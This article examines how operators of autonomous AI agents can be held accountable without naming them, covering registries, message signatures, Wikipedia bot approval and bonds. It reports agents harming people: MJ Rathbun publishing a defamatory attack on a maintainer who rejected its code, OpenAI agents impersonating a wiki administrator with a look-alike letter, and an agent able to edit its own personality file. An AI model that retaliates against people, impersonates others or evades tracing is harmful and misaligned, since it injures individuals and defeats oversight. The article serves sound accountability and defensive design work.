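# Holding the operators of autonomous AI agents accountable without revealing who they are

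## Agents whose operators cannot be named

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions, such as posting, paying or changing files, with little step-by-step human direction. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it running and can stop it, and is often not the company that trained the underlying model. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, calls language models "copilots", which produce content on request, and agents "autopilots", which plan and act towards a goal under limited oversight. An agent may take a harmful action that nobody wrote, read or approved beforehand, but somebody still chose to run the agent. If nobody can find that operator, the victim cannot question them, sue them or make them pay for the damage.

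Operator accountability covers the rules and mechanisms that make an agent's operator answerable. The simplest mechanism would be to publish every operator's name, but some operators have good reasons to resist that. Anyone who designs a scheme for a platform, a registry or an insurer therefore has to work out how much accountability remains when the legal name stays private.

### The MJ Rathbun case

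In February 2026 an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. The project requires a human in the loop who can show that they understand any new code, and the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh by name of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh (2026) writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had searched the internet for his personal information and presented invented details as fact. About a quarter of the online comments he later saw took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link straight to its blog.

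The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that anyone can install on a personal computer without identifying themselves. No central company can switch such agents off. Shambaugh wrote that whoever deploys one is responsible for it in theory, but that finding out whose computer it runs on is "impossible" in practice.

The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. They had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and had switched between models from several providers so that no single company saw everything the agent did. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator described the affair as a "social experiment" under very light supervision. The operator denied ordering the post or reading it before publication, and apologised to Shambaugh if the experiment had "personally harmed"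 him. They did not explain why they had left the agent running for those six days.

How the post came about is still uncertain. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted autonomously, meaning that the operator neither ordered nor reviewed the attack, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. His main evidence for autonomy is the account's activity on GitHub, the code-hosting site where the dispute began. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours in. The research and writing also came too quickly for a person to have done them. The agent's plain-English personality file, SOUL.md, contained instructions to hold strong opinions and not to stand down. The operator may have written those lines, or the agent may have added them, since OpenClaw lets an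 agent edit its own file. The evidence for autonomy is not conclusive, because the operator could message the agent throughout the 59 hours and may have made up the published file.

These odds are one well-informed victim's judgement, made without logs from the operator's machine. They matter for deciding how much blame the operator deserves, because ordering an attack is worse than failing to watch for one. But they matter less for deciding who should answer for the attack, since all three readings lead back to the same unnamed person.

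Shambaugh got a fair amount without knowing the operator's name. He had the agent's public activity record, its personality file, a description of the set-up and an apology of sorts. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account went inactive. He could not get proof that the operator's story was true, logs of anything the agent did outside GitHub, or the history of the personality file. The operator claimed not to know when its most combative lines had appeared. Shambaugh does not mention any compensation in his posts.

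### Pseudonyms and anonymity

A pseudonym is a lasting name or key that others can recognise again but that does not reveal the legal person behind it. Anonymity means acting with no lasting identifier, so that nobody can connect two actions by the same person. People often use the words interchangeably, which obscures the fact that in the Rathbun case only the agent had a pseudonym, "MJ Rathbun". Anyone could inspect the agent's history under that name, but its operator had no lasting identifier and could start a second agent that no one would connect with the first.

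Schneier's *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* reproduces an email that shows a more candid arrangement. The sender introduced itself as an autonomous agent and listed the rules it ran under, which barred it from borrowing its operator's identity, forging documents, or claiming to be human if someone sincerely asked. Those rules keep the operator's name private without deceiving anyone about what sent the message, but they give the recipient no way to reach the operator.

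### The four parts of accountability

Holding an operator to account requires attributing the act to them, getting an answer from them, imposing a penalty and compensating the victim. Each can fail while the rest succeed, and some depend much more than others on knowing the operator's legal name.

Attribution means showing which agent did something and which account or person is behind that agent. In the Rathbun case, identifying the agent took no effort, but identifying the account or person behind it failed. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib) uses the term "thin identity" for this missing link, which ties every action an AI takes to a human principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. The paper compares it to the know-your-customer rules that make banks tie transactions to identifiable people. Courts need the link too. Masnick (2026) describes an August 2026 ruling in which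 the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, held that under the federal hacking law it is a person, not the agent, who does the "accessing", which leaves the harder question of which person.

Thin identity requires a path from an agent's act to a human, but the public need not be able to follow it. A registry entry or a cryptographic key can provide that path while the person's name is kept in a confidential file.

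The path is hard to build for two reasons. First, a primary agent may break a request into subtasks and hand them to specialised agents, often from different companies. Srinivasan (2026), who describes such systems, argues that emerging liability rules still assume a single agent, and she wants lawmakers to mandate traceability before harms force courts to improvise. Second, anyone who runs an agent risks liability, so Arbel and colleagues expect every user, careless or malicious, to prefer that the agent's actions be hard to trace. Rotating among model providers made the Rathbun operator's agent harder to trace, since a request to any one provider would have turned up only a fragment of its activity.

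Getting an answer means that someone explains what happened and others can check the explanation. Before anyone had claimed the agent, Shambaugh proposed a test that an anonymous claimant could pass. The claimant would message him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Only someone who controls the account could post the key there, so a match would tie the sender to the agent without revealing anything else. The operator eventually posted on the agent's own blog, which showed control of the blog but did not verify the rest of the story. Complete activity logs would have come much closer to verifying that story than a legal name, which would not have verified it directly.

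A name does help in another way, because a person with a reputation has something to lose by lying. The technology site Ars Technica covered the affair in an article with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented. The site published a statement admitting the error, its reporter apologised, and more than 1,300 people commented on the statement. Shambaugh treats this as a case of accountability working, since everyone knew whom to blame and the publication had to earn back its readers' trust. A pseudonym with years of standing could work the same way, because its owner would also have a reputation to lose, but the owner of a week-old account has almost nothing to lose.

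Only some penalties require the operator's legal name. A court cannot jail an operator or collect a fine without knowing who the operator is. But a platform can suspend an account without knowing who owns it, and if the operator has deposited money in advance as a bond, whoever holds it can keep it after a proven violation. Penalties on accounts are limited because the operator loses only the money and effort needed to replace the account. Moltbook, a platform for agents of this type, asked newcomers only for an unverified account on X. Arbel and colleagues estimate that starting a new instance of a model is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity.

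Compensating a victim requires money that is available for the purpose. The victim can seek it by suing a named defendant, but a deposit or an insurance policy can also pay the victim, even if they never learn who the operator was.

### Who might know the name

Some people may know an operator's name while others do not. At least five parties might have it, and they would use it differently.

Members of the public who know an operator's name can use it to shame or threaten the operator. A person or firm that deals with the agent wants to know whether to trust it and where to turn if things go wrong. Assurance from someone who has checked the operator and will pay valid claims may serve as well as the name. A platform has to recognise banned operators who return, which may require an identity check at sign-up, but it doesn't have to show the result to other users. An insurer needs to know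 whom it covers so that it can price the risk and recover money after fraud. A court needs the name whenever it wants its order to bind the operator personally and not just a deposit.

The Rathbun operator could have told only Shambaugh their name. They could also have given it to a third party that would release it only under stated conditions, which is called identity escrow. The operator did neither, so Shambaugh could only try to expose them publicly or rely on an anonymous letter that he could not verify.

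### The case for withholding names and the case against

Of the reasons for not naming operators, the Rathbun affair best illustrates harassment. The story drew a large and angry audience, and a named operator would have faced all of it at once. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and demographic but kept them to himself because he did not think a witch hunt would be productive. An agent had assembled a personal attack on him using only his name and the open internet, and he warned that AI could link people's reused usernames to facts that nobody else knows. A public register would give operators' names to anyone with a grievance, who could then use an agent to attack them in the same way.

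Some operators have more ordinary, commercial reasons to stay unnamed. A company could reveal its buying plans to suppliers by running a purchasing agent under its own name, or its product plans to rivals by testing a new agent in public. Political risk is more serious and harder to design around. Someone whose agent translates banned news for readers in an authoritarian state may fear that state's courts more than public harassment, so a rule that hides the operator's name from the public but lets every court obtain it would not protect them.

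None of this excuses an operator from responsibility. The Rathbun agent attacked a man using his legal name while its own operator stayed hidden, and many people find that imbalance the most offensive part of the case. Fear of harassment is a reason to keep an operator's name off the internet, but a poor reason to withhold it from an adjudicator who has found the complaint proven and must keep the name confidential.

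Many in the technology industry hold that no agent should act anonymously. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* summarises a workshop on agents whose participants disagreed about how fast agents are developing but agreed that the ability to tell who is acting, and on whose behalf, "remains deeply limited". Login and logging systems are built on the assumption that an identifiable human is behind each action, and agents that work across several tools and organisations break that assumption. Shambaugh argues more broadly that hiring, journalism and law all rely on tracing actions to individuals. He writes that one malicious person could previously ruin a few lives at a time but can now reach thousands with a hundred agents.

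The volume of agent activity is already growing. Koebler (2026), in *There’s a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet*, reports that his newsroom received many emails in the late summer of 2026 whose senders claimed to be agents. The sender of one pitch to the newsroom boasted of agents that hold wallets and spend from them while "no human approves any of it". The problem will be worse if secrecy has no drawbacks for operators, because it will then appeal most to those who expect complaints.

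The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Shambaugh called for laws on operator liability and ownership traceability, and in the same post invited the operator to contact him anonymously. He wanted a reliable link between the agent and a responsible person, but did not ask for that person's name to be public. The objection to anonymity is very strong when anonymity means having no lasting identifier. It is much weaker against a pseudonym backed by a verified person and some money, where it depends on whether the verification is sound and the money is sufficient.

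### When a name is not enough

Even if Shambaugh had learned the operator's name and won a lawsuit, he might have collected nothing. Lawyers call a defendant with too few reachable assets to pay for the harm they cause "judgment-proof". Arbel and colleagues list this among the practical limits of holding human principals liable, along with principals being dead, hard to locate or outside the court's jurisdiction.

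Limited assets reduce an operator's incentive to take care as well as the victim's compensation. If an agent causes harm, a court can extract at most the amount of the harm or the operator's reachable assets, whichever is smaller. An operator with $2,000 loses the same $2,000 whether the agent causes $50,000 or $5 million of damage, so liability gives that operator no further financial reason to take care beyond the first $2,000. A victim has no reason to bring a lawsuit that costs more than $2,000, and an operator who can foresee that has little to fear from being named.

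Agents make this situation common because they let people without much wealth do serious harm. A haulage firm has to own or lease lorries before it can cause a road accident, and creditors can seize what it owns. Running an agent takes a laptop and a small computing budget. The agent that wrote to Schneier reported $4.75 in its wallet. Another, which called itself Kudzu and wrote to Koebler's newsroom, reported that its creator had spent $147.17 on computing and that it had earned nothing. Either could publish a defamatory post as easily as a rich company's agent.

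Arbel and colleagues propose that AIs act through "algorithmic corporations", legal entities owned by identifiable humans and run by AIs, which can hold property and be sued in their own name. This would settle who owns the agent. But a victim could collect damages only if the corporation had money, and one with Kudzu's balance sheet would be as judgment-proof as an individual with the same finances.

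Large operators can afford to compensate victims, but victims may not know whom to claim against. Moody (2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. They impersonated an administrator through an account name in which a Cyrillic letter replaced the Latin letter it resembles. OpenAI had ample funds, yet it seems to have known of the incident for many months before disclosing it, and until then anyone with a claim lacked a defendant. If an operator confesses at once but has little money, the victim has a defendant who cannot pay, and only funds committed before the harm, through a bond or an insurance policy, can change that.

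## Registering an agent and tying its actions to one account

A bond or an insurance policy pays out only after someone has shown that the agent it covers caused the harm. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) divides that task into linking an action to an agent and linking the agent to the person or company legally responsible for it. A scheme can also link the agent to a pseudonymous account instead, as long as it is certain which account an action belongs to.

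### From a key pair to a revoked credential

Digital signatures are the usual way to link an action to an agent. The agent's software generates a private key, which it never shares and uses to sign messages, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the private key made a signature. A password could also identify the agent, but the service would have to know the password and could then forge the agent's messages. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft web standard for signed bot requests, rules out shared secrets such as passwords partly for this reason. Signatures should provide non-repudiation, meaning that a signer cannot plausibly deny having signed.

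Next, someone has to record whose key it is. In Meunier and Major's design, the operator does this without a registrar by publishing the public key in a directory at a web address, which becomes the agent's identifier. Alternatively, a registrar can open an account for the operator and issue a signed credential tying the agent's key to that account. He et al. describe a Chinese national system of this kind, in which a person passes one identity check and then links each new agent separately. They treat linking as the moment the operator knowingly accepts responsibility for that agent.

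Self-publication is cheaper, but it makes penalties easy to escape. Meunier and Major acknowledge that an agent can abandon one address and set up another, and that their protocol is meant for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. A scheme that imposes penalties needs a registrar, or at least a deposit tied to the address.

The agent then signs its requests, adding three header fields to each: the signature, the address of the key directory, and a list of which parts of the request the signature covers, which key made it and when it expires. The receiving site fetches the directory, finds the key and checks the signature. It saves a copy of the directory for later requests. A valid signature shows that someone who holds a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major warn that it does not identify the operator, and that a harmful or unauthorized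 agent can also produce a valid signature.

At a minimum, the signature must cover the name of the receiving site and the address of the key directory. It need not cover the page, the type of request or the body, which carries the text of a post. Anyone who observed an agent's request to read a page could therefore reuse its minimal signature on a request that posts a comment to the same site, until the signature expired. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. They left the body optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages, and covering the body would force agents to hold whole uploads in memory before sending them.

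Signing only the site's name is sensible for web crawlers, but it isn't enough for a scheme that has to prove defamation, because the operator could claim that someone else wrote the post and the signature would not refute it. The protocol allows stronger protections but doesn't require them, so a service that wants evidence should require the signature to cover the page address, the type of request and a digest of the body, which is a short fingerprint computed from its contents. The service should also require a number that it accepts only once, so that a copied request fails.

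The service also has to keep each credential it verifies for later audit or legal action, as He et al. propose. If it discards the signature after checking it, it is left with an ordinary log entry, which it could have forged. It should also save the public key, because nobody can check an old signature without it, and Meunier and Major tell operators to remove expired keys from their directories. A registrar could instead keep a dated history of each agent's keys, so that each service doesn't have to save them.

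Finally, someone must be able to withdraw a key. Meunier and Major do not define a way to revoke one. The operator can delete a key from the directory, but each site keeps accepting it until the site's saved copy expires, which takes a day in their sample directory. In He and colleagues' design, the agent shows a freshly generated credential with each call, so a withdrawal takes effect at the next call.

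Who can withdraw the key also matters. An operator will delete a stolen key but has no reason to delete one that signed something shameful, so removal from a directory the operator controls cannot serve as a penalty. A registrar can cut off all of an operator's agents at once without publishing the operator's name. He and colleagues call this power "a pseudonymous kill switch" and concede that they have not settled what appeal a blocked operator would have. A private registrar would also have to settle this, since a mistaken revocation could close a small business for a week.

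### How detailed the records should be

He and colleagues use the term "accountability surface" for the set of actions that leave a verified, retained record tying them to a registered agent. The designer decides how large this set is. At one extreme, no action leaves a record. An agent may instead prove its identity either once per session, when it connects, or with every request. At the finest setting, it also signs each message it sends within a session.

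Suppose an agent logs in to a forum, makes 40 requests and posts three comments, one of them defamatory. The table shows what information the forum would hold under each setting.

| Record kept | What it proves about the comment | What it reveals about the operator's other activity | When revocation takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per session | The agent opened the session in which the comment appeared | When and how often the agent visits | At the next login, unless the forum ends the session |
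| Per call | The agent made the request that posted the comment | Each page it read and each thing it did | At the next call |
| Per message | The agent sent those exact words | A signed copy of everything it wrote | At the next signed message |

Session records are better suited to tracking what people do than what agents do. Tang and Saadé (2026) point out in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* that digital identity today centres on accounts and logins, whereas an agent may log in once and then take thousands of actions on its own. It may also manage other agents or act for several people. Proof of the login is then weak evidence of who took any particular action. Sites may be tempted to rely on it anyway, because checking a signature on every request takes computing time. Meunier and Major allow a busy site to check one signature and then issue a session token for later requests,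 but they note that someone could steal the token. The thief's posts would then appear to come from the agent.

More detailed records reduce the operator's privacy. Within one service, the agent's identifier links all its calls. Several services can pool their records and match them on that identifier to build a profile of what the agent did across the web. He et al. accept this loss of privacy to have a stable public identifier. The profile contains no name, but it may still reveal who the operator is, for example if the agent books all of one household's appointments.

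In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) gives examples of people who would mind having their agent's actions tied to one account. One uses an agent to navigate websites because of a disability, and another is looking for a new contract without telling current clients. She argues that an agent's requests can reveal more than a browsing history does. A list of airline sites suggests that someone is travelling, but their instructions to an agent might also show that they have a medical condition, a spending limit and a job interview that their employer does not know about.

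Changing keys does little to prevent such profiling. Meunier and Major advise agents to rotate keys and avoid long-lived identifiers, but in their protocol a site recognises an agent by its web address, which stays the same when the key changes. An operator could use a separate address for each service, with a registrar that knows they all belong to one account. Two services could not then match their records by address, and the registrar could still revoke everything at once. This looks worthwhile for personal agents, even though services could no longer warn each other directly about a bad agent and would have to report it to the registrar.

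The level of detail can also vary with the action. An agent that reads public pages hardly needs to leave a record. One that publishes, pays or changes other people's files should sign the content of each such action, because these are the actions that lead to claims. He and colleagues similarly distinguish between services that require accountability, which demand a credential, and others, which may accept calls without one. A service should keep the records until the deadline for claims has passed and then delete them, because after that their only use is to profile the operator.

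### Sub-agents, swapped models and stolen keys

Agents often start other agents to do part of a task. In He and colleagues' design, sub-agents that use the same connecting software as their parent also use its key, so a signed record can be traced to the group but not to the member that acted. This matters little when penalizing the operator, who is responsible for all of them, but it makes repair harder. The operator cannot tell from the record which sub-agent to fix, and revoking the key stops them all. Registering separate keys to one account would solve both problems, though it would require some extra administration.

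Sharing a key is much worse when the sub-agent belongs to another company, as in the multi-company chains Srinivasan describes, because the first operator would then be held accountable for the other company's software. Meunier and Major offer a partial remedy. In their example, Alice's agent fetches a page through a remote browser. The agent signs its request, and the browser adds its own signature, which also covers the agent's. The signatures show the site that the browser passed on a request carrying the agent's signature, but not whether Alice's agent authorised the browser to act for it. The protocol leaves such delegation for a later specification.

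A key also cannot show what software is using it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes an operator who registers an agent, builds up a good reputation and then secretly replaces its model with a malicious one, keeping the same identifier and key. The paper proposes registering a fingerprint of the model and comparing the agent's later behaviour with it. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the agent prove cryptographically that it is running the registered program, after a biometric check on its user. In the paper's prototype, checking such a proof takes milliseconds.

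A basic scheme can do without these proofs of which model an agent ran, because the operator is liable for whatever the account does. An insurer that set its price after testing one model has more reason to want them. They would be hard to apply to an agent like MJ Rathbun, whose operator switched between models from several providers. Those models run on the providers' servers, where a customer cannot fingerprint them.

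Stolen keys threaten the scheme more directly, because a thief's signature is as valid as the owner's. The operator can delete the key and publish a new one, but has no way to warn the sites that saved the old one. Short expiry times limit how long a copied signature works, but a thief who has the key itself can keep signing until those sites refresh their copies. If the person harmed bears the loss, every operator accused of harm has a reason to claim theft, and a dishonest one could leak a key on purpose. A better rule is to hold the account responsible for everything signed with its key until the operator has reported the theft and services have had time to stop accepting the key. Operators would then have a reason to guard their keys and report thefts quickly.

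An attacker can also frame an innocent operator without stealing a key, if a site checks signatures carelessly. The attacker publishes a key at their own address and sends a signed request, so that the site saves the key. They then sign a second request with the same key but name the victim's address. If the site looks up saved keys without checking which address each came from, it will accept the signature and blame the victim. The victim cannot detect this, because the site never contacts the victim's directory. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to match the address and the key as a pair. An accountability scheme should test a service for this flaw before anyone can lose a deposit based on its records.

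### Harm outside the signed channel

Most web requests carry no signature, and Meunier and Major insist that a missing signature is not evidence of anything. The sender may be a person, an old program or an agent whose operator wants to hide. He et al. likewise limit their guarantee to signed actions and calls that carry a credential. If an agent does harm in any other way, investigators must rely on ordinary evidence such as payment trails and server logs.

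The largest weakness of registration is that an operator can register a well-behaved agent and run a second one unsigned. An operator can also use a privately run blog to publish an attack, since no independent service checks credentials there. Registration covers these operators only if the services that agents need refuse unsigned requests, at least for actions that can hurt someone. The protocol lets a site reject a request and ask the sender to sign it. For example, a code-hosting site might let anyone read its projects but require a signature from automated accounts before they submit changes, though it would still have to recognise automated accounts that claim to be human.

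### Web standards in late 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, had not finished any of this work by December 2026. Its working group on bot authentication adopted Meunier and Major's draft on 1 September 2026. The draft can still change, and this version expires on 5 March 2027. Developers have written software for it, including a browser extension and plug-ins for web servers. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google, two companies with a great deal of influence over web traffic. None of this shows how many agents sign their requests or whether signing reduces abuse.

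The protocol aims to let a site recognize a party it has dealt with before, and to let an operator tie that identity to a domain name if it wants to. It does not cover authenticating human users or sharing one site's opinion of an agent with another. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to a particular person and suggest using a role or company name instead. Their protocol therefore supports pseudonymous operators fairly well, but it leaves penalties entirely to others.

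A related draft explicitly includes a pseudonymous option. Pauly (2026) asked another IETF working group in February whether to adopt the draft, which describes four ways of distributing keys. One puts a pseudonymous key in the request itself, and the others include identified signers and delegation.

Work on tracing an action through a chain of agents is at an earlier stage. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF in May for a meeting that might lead to a working group. She argued that system logs and permission systems each record part of what happened, but no common format connects a user's intent, the chain of delegation and the resulting action across organisations. An investigator may therefore be unable to establish who started an action, under what authority, and how the agent's permissions changed. The supporting proposal,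 *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), would create audit records that let investigators reconstruct the whole chain.

The IETF declined the request in July. In November it held a preliminary session at its San Francisco meeting on whether to start the work and how to limit it. The agenda barred presentations of proposed solutions and gave most of the time to use cases, the draft charter and open discussion. It also listed privacy and the difference between logging and auditing. Anyone designing a scheme now cannot count on a finished standard for delegation.

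Flanagan, who writes about digital identity, reports that participants in the San Francisco meetings had trouble with an even more basic distinction, whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. Existing login standards have often blurred the two. A scheme for operator accountability must identify the running copy, because thousands of unrelated people may run the same program. Flanagan also doubts that every party to a transaction needs to know everything about an agent. A service can confirm that an agent has authority to act without learning who gave it that authority. She worries that the information exchanged to establish trust in agents could let services track the agents' users.

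### Wikipedia's rules for bots

Wikipedia has held pseudonymous bot operators accountable for about two decades without cryptography. Under the English edition's bot policy, an operator applies in public and describes what the bot will do, how often it will run and how it works. Other editors comment, and a volunteer committee called the Bot Approvals Group may then allow a short trial with a limited number of edits. If the trial goes well, the group approves that task, and the bot needs new approval for a substantially different one.

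A Wikipedia bot edits from its own account, whose page must name the operator's account. Wikipedia does not ask for the operator's legal name, and many operators use a pseudonym. It expects them to answer questions about the bot promptly and politely, and holds them responsible for the bot's edits. Administrators can block a bot that runs without approval or goes beyond its approved task. The software automatically and permanently records each edit under the bot's account, and editors can undo harmful edits with a few clicks.

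The procedure works as a penalty system partly because operators have something to lose. Applicants usually need a history of useful editing, and if their bot causes trouble, they risk the standing of their main account. An anonymous newcomer has no such account to lose, but is also unlikely to get approval. The procedure is weakest against operators who never apply. If an unapproved account is blocked, its operator can make another, although a few trusted volunteers can examine technical data to connect accounts that belong to the same person.

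In March 2026, English Wikipedia blocked TomWikiAssist, an account that an AI agent had been using to write articles. The agent acknowledged being an AI when editors asked, but it had no approval to run as a bot. This was sufficient grounds for the block, so editors did not have to prove that the articles had harmed anyone or identify the agent's operator. The agent then wrote blog posts complaining about its treatment, much as MJ Rathbun had done a month earlier. Also in March, English Wikipedia prohibited the use of language models to generate or rewrite article text, with narrow exceptions for copy-editing and translation, so approval as a bot would no longer allow an agent to write articles.

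English Wikipedia has approved more than 2,000 bot tasks, and a few hundred accounts have bot status, so volunteers can run such a procedure at a moderate scale. It is unclear how much harm the procedure prevents, because nobody knows how many bots run without approval, and there seems to be no study comparing damage with and without the approval step. Volunteers also need time to read applications, and an agent can produce text faster than they can review it, which is one reason a community may prefer a ban.

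The World Wide Web Consortium's Credentials Community Group works on the type of digital credentials that agents could use to identify themselves. According to the minutes, *CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026), the group banned all non-human agents from its mailing list so that every message would come from an identifiable individual. At the same meeting, it watched a demonstration of a system for agent identity, delegation and audit trails. A ban is simpler than such a system, but it also excludes agents whose operators would have been willing to answer for them.

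### Private verification and labels

Discord, a chat platform, verifies the developers of large bots without showing users their legal names. Since 2020, a bot has had to pass verification before it can join more than 100 servers, which are Discord's separate communities. The developer shows a government identity document to an outside verification company, and users see a mark on the verified bot. This gives Discord a way to recognise a banned developer who returns, which Wikipedia mostly lacks.

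The threshold keeps the burden off hobbyists, but it measures a bot's reach rather than its capacity for harm. An agent that torments one person in one server, or cheats a single customer out of a large sum, would never come near 100 servers. A platform that copied this approach for agents could ask for verification earlier when an agent can spend money or publish outside the platform. There appear to be no public figures on whether verified developers cause less harm than others, or on how often Discord has used a developer's identity to resolve a complaint.

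Labelling laws require less of the operator. California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a commercial transaction or influence their vote. Operators are not liable if they clearly disclose that the account is a bot. They do not have to include their names in the disclosure, and the act sets up no register of operators. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had objected to earlier versions of the bill, partly because people accused of being bots might have had to give up their anonymity to prove they were human. The European Union's AI Act similarly requires providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious.

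Evidence that the California law has changed anything is hard to find. The law does not require reporting, so there is no official count of compliant bots. The state can pursue violations through its general unfair competition law, but there seems to be no public record of a case that depended on the bot act. Even perfect compliance would not have helped Shambaugh, because he already knew that an agent had written the post about him, and the post was not meant to sell anything or win a vote.

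## How large a bond must be

A registry can tie a harmful post to an account, but an operator who can abandon the account loses little by misusing it. A bond gives the operator something to lose. Whoever holds the bond can take the money without learning whose it is, so a bond can deter misuse without revealing the operator's name.

Economists first studied such bonds for people whose names were known. To stop officials from taking bribes, Becker and Stigler (1974) proposed in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* that each official pay an entrance fee equal to the temptation to take them. The official would receive the income on the fee as extra salary and get the fee back as a pension. An official dismissed for corruption would lose the pension.

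Ordinary liability gives poor defendants much less incentive to take care. In Shavell's model of strict liability (*The Judgment Proof Problem*, 1986), people with fewer assets take less care, and those with very few take none. People with fewer assets also have less reason to insure. If someone with $30,000 could cause $100,000 of harm, 70% of the premium for full cover would pay for losses they would never have borne. A compulsory bond guarantees that a victim can collect at least some of the defendant's money.

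*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) discusses two ways to make agents accountable. One is to register each agent to a person who is liable for everything it does, but few legal systems hold people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor prevent. The other is to let people sue the agent itself, as they can sue a company, and require it to hold assets that a court "or comparable digital institution" could seize. Hadfield and Koh present this second approach as a possibility, without saying it is better.

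A bond can put assets at risk without making the agent a legal person, because the operator can agree to the forfeiture by contract. Carroll (2026) describes a commercial system built on this idea in *Economic Bonds and Cryptographic Identity as Digital Institutions for AI Agent Governance*. He argues that it avoids the foreseeability problem, because the operator accepts the loss in advance and the system only has to verify that a failure occurred.

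### The sum that deters

Suppose an operator could gain g by misusing an agent. Let B be the bond and q the chance that someone detects the misconduct, proves it and charges it to the bond. Misconduct costs the operator qB on average, so it is unprofitable if qB > g. If g is $2,000 and q is 0.6, the bond must exceed $2,000 ÷ 0.6, or about $3,333. A bond of $2,000 would be too small, because the operator would lose only $1,200 on average and come out $800 ahead.

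This calculation assumes that the operator cares only about average gains and losses, risks nothing except the bond, and keeps the $2,000 even when caught. If the scheme can also recover the $2,000, a bond of just over $1,333 is enough.

A low chance of detection makes the bond very expensive. If q is 0.05, the bond must exceed $40,000 to deter the same $2,000 offence. In theory, a large enough penalty can make up for almost any lack of monitoring, but as *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* notes, governments are constrained by the principle that a punishment should fit the crime. A private scheme would also struggle to find honest operators willing to deposit $40,000. Doubling the chance of detection halves the required bond, and is often cheaper than requiring the larger one.

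Wrongful penalties also raise the required bond. *BE-CTDE* (2026), which designs deposits for groups of AI agents, derives a condition for systems that sometimes penalise honest agents. Deterrence depends on the difference between the chance of losing the bond after cheating and the chance of losing it after behaving honestly. If the second chance is 0.1, the difference in the example falls to 0.5 and the bond must exceed $4,000, leaving aside any rewards for honest work. An honest operator would then lose $400 on average and have good reason not to join the scheme.

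### The sum that compensates

A victim's loss may be unrelated to what the operator gained. MJ Rathbun's operator apparently made no money from the attack on Shambaugh, so a bond based on financial gain would have been close to zero.

A bond meant to compensate victims must cover all the claims that can be open at once. Suppose an agent makes bookings for 10 customers a day, can cost each of them up to $400, and gives them 30 days to complain. As many as 300 customers could have a claim at the same time, so full cover requires $120,000. One software fault can affect every customer, so it is not safe to assume that only a few bookings will go wrong. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of the same agent may make the same mistakes, in which case the errors do not average out.

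Limiting what the agent can do is often easier than raising $120,000. A spending limit of $100 per customer and a 10-day complaint period reduce the maximum to $10,000. But the shorter period means that customers who notice the problem after day 10 get nothing.

A scheme meant to both deter fraud and compensate victims needs a bond equal to the larger of the two sums, and it must take enough of that bond. If a fraud earns the operator $2,000 and costs the victim $2,000, and the scheme takes only the victim's loss, the operator expects to lose only $1,200, however large the bond. To deter the fraud, the scheme must also take a penalty, which it could put into a fund for other victims.

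The required size of the bond also depends on the rule for forfeiting it. Shavell shows that people with limited assets have a stronger incentive to take care if they are liable only when careless. Suppose that checking an agent's work costs $300 and cuts the chance of a $50,000 loss from 2% to 1%. The check is worthwhile, since it prevents $500 of harm on average. If the operator forfeits the bond after any such loss, checking saves the operator 1% of the bond on average, so the bond must exceed $30,000 to make checking pay. If only operators who failed to check forfeit it, checking saves 2% of the bond, so the bond need only exceed $15,000. But victims of a careful operator then receive nothing from the bond.

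### One bond shared by 100 agents

Now suppose an operator runs 100 agents behind a single bond of $3,334, which is about $33 per agent. If all of them commit the $2,000 offence at once, the operator gains $200,000 and can lose at most $3,334.

The protection fails with far fewer than 100 agents. If two agents cheat and each has an independent 0.6 chance of being caught, the chance that at least one is caught is 0.84. The operator then expects to lose about $2,800 and gain $4,000.

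The registry could require a separate bond for each agent, or $333,400 in total. Alternatively, it could hold one common bond and take all of it when any agent cheats. A common bond of a little over $200,000 would be enough, because detection is almost certain if all 100 agents cheat, but an honest company could lose all of it because of one faulty agent. Separate bonds seem fairer. Either way, the registry has to know which agents belong to the same account.

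### What tied-up money costs

An honest operator eventually gets the bond back but cannot use the money in the meantime. A hobbyist who borrows $3,334 on a credit card at 20% pays about $667 a year in interest. A company that can borrow at 6% pays about $200. If the escrow account earns 4% interest for the operator, as Becker and Stigler's entrance fee would earn income for the official, the net cost falls to about $533 for the hobbyist and $67 for the company.

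For a hobbyist, even the lower figure may exceed the cost of the whole project, as it would have for the creator of the Kudzu agent. A company with 100 separately bonded agents would pay about $20,000 a year at 6%. That is a minor expense if the agents do valuable work, but it could rule out agents that each earn a few dollars a week.

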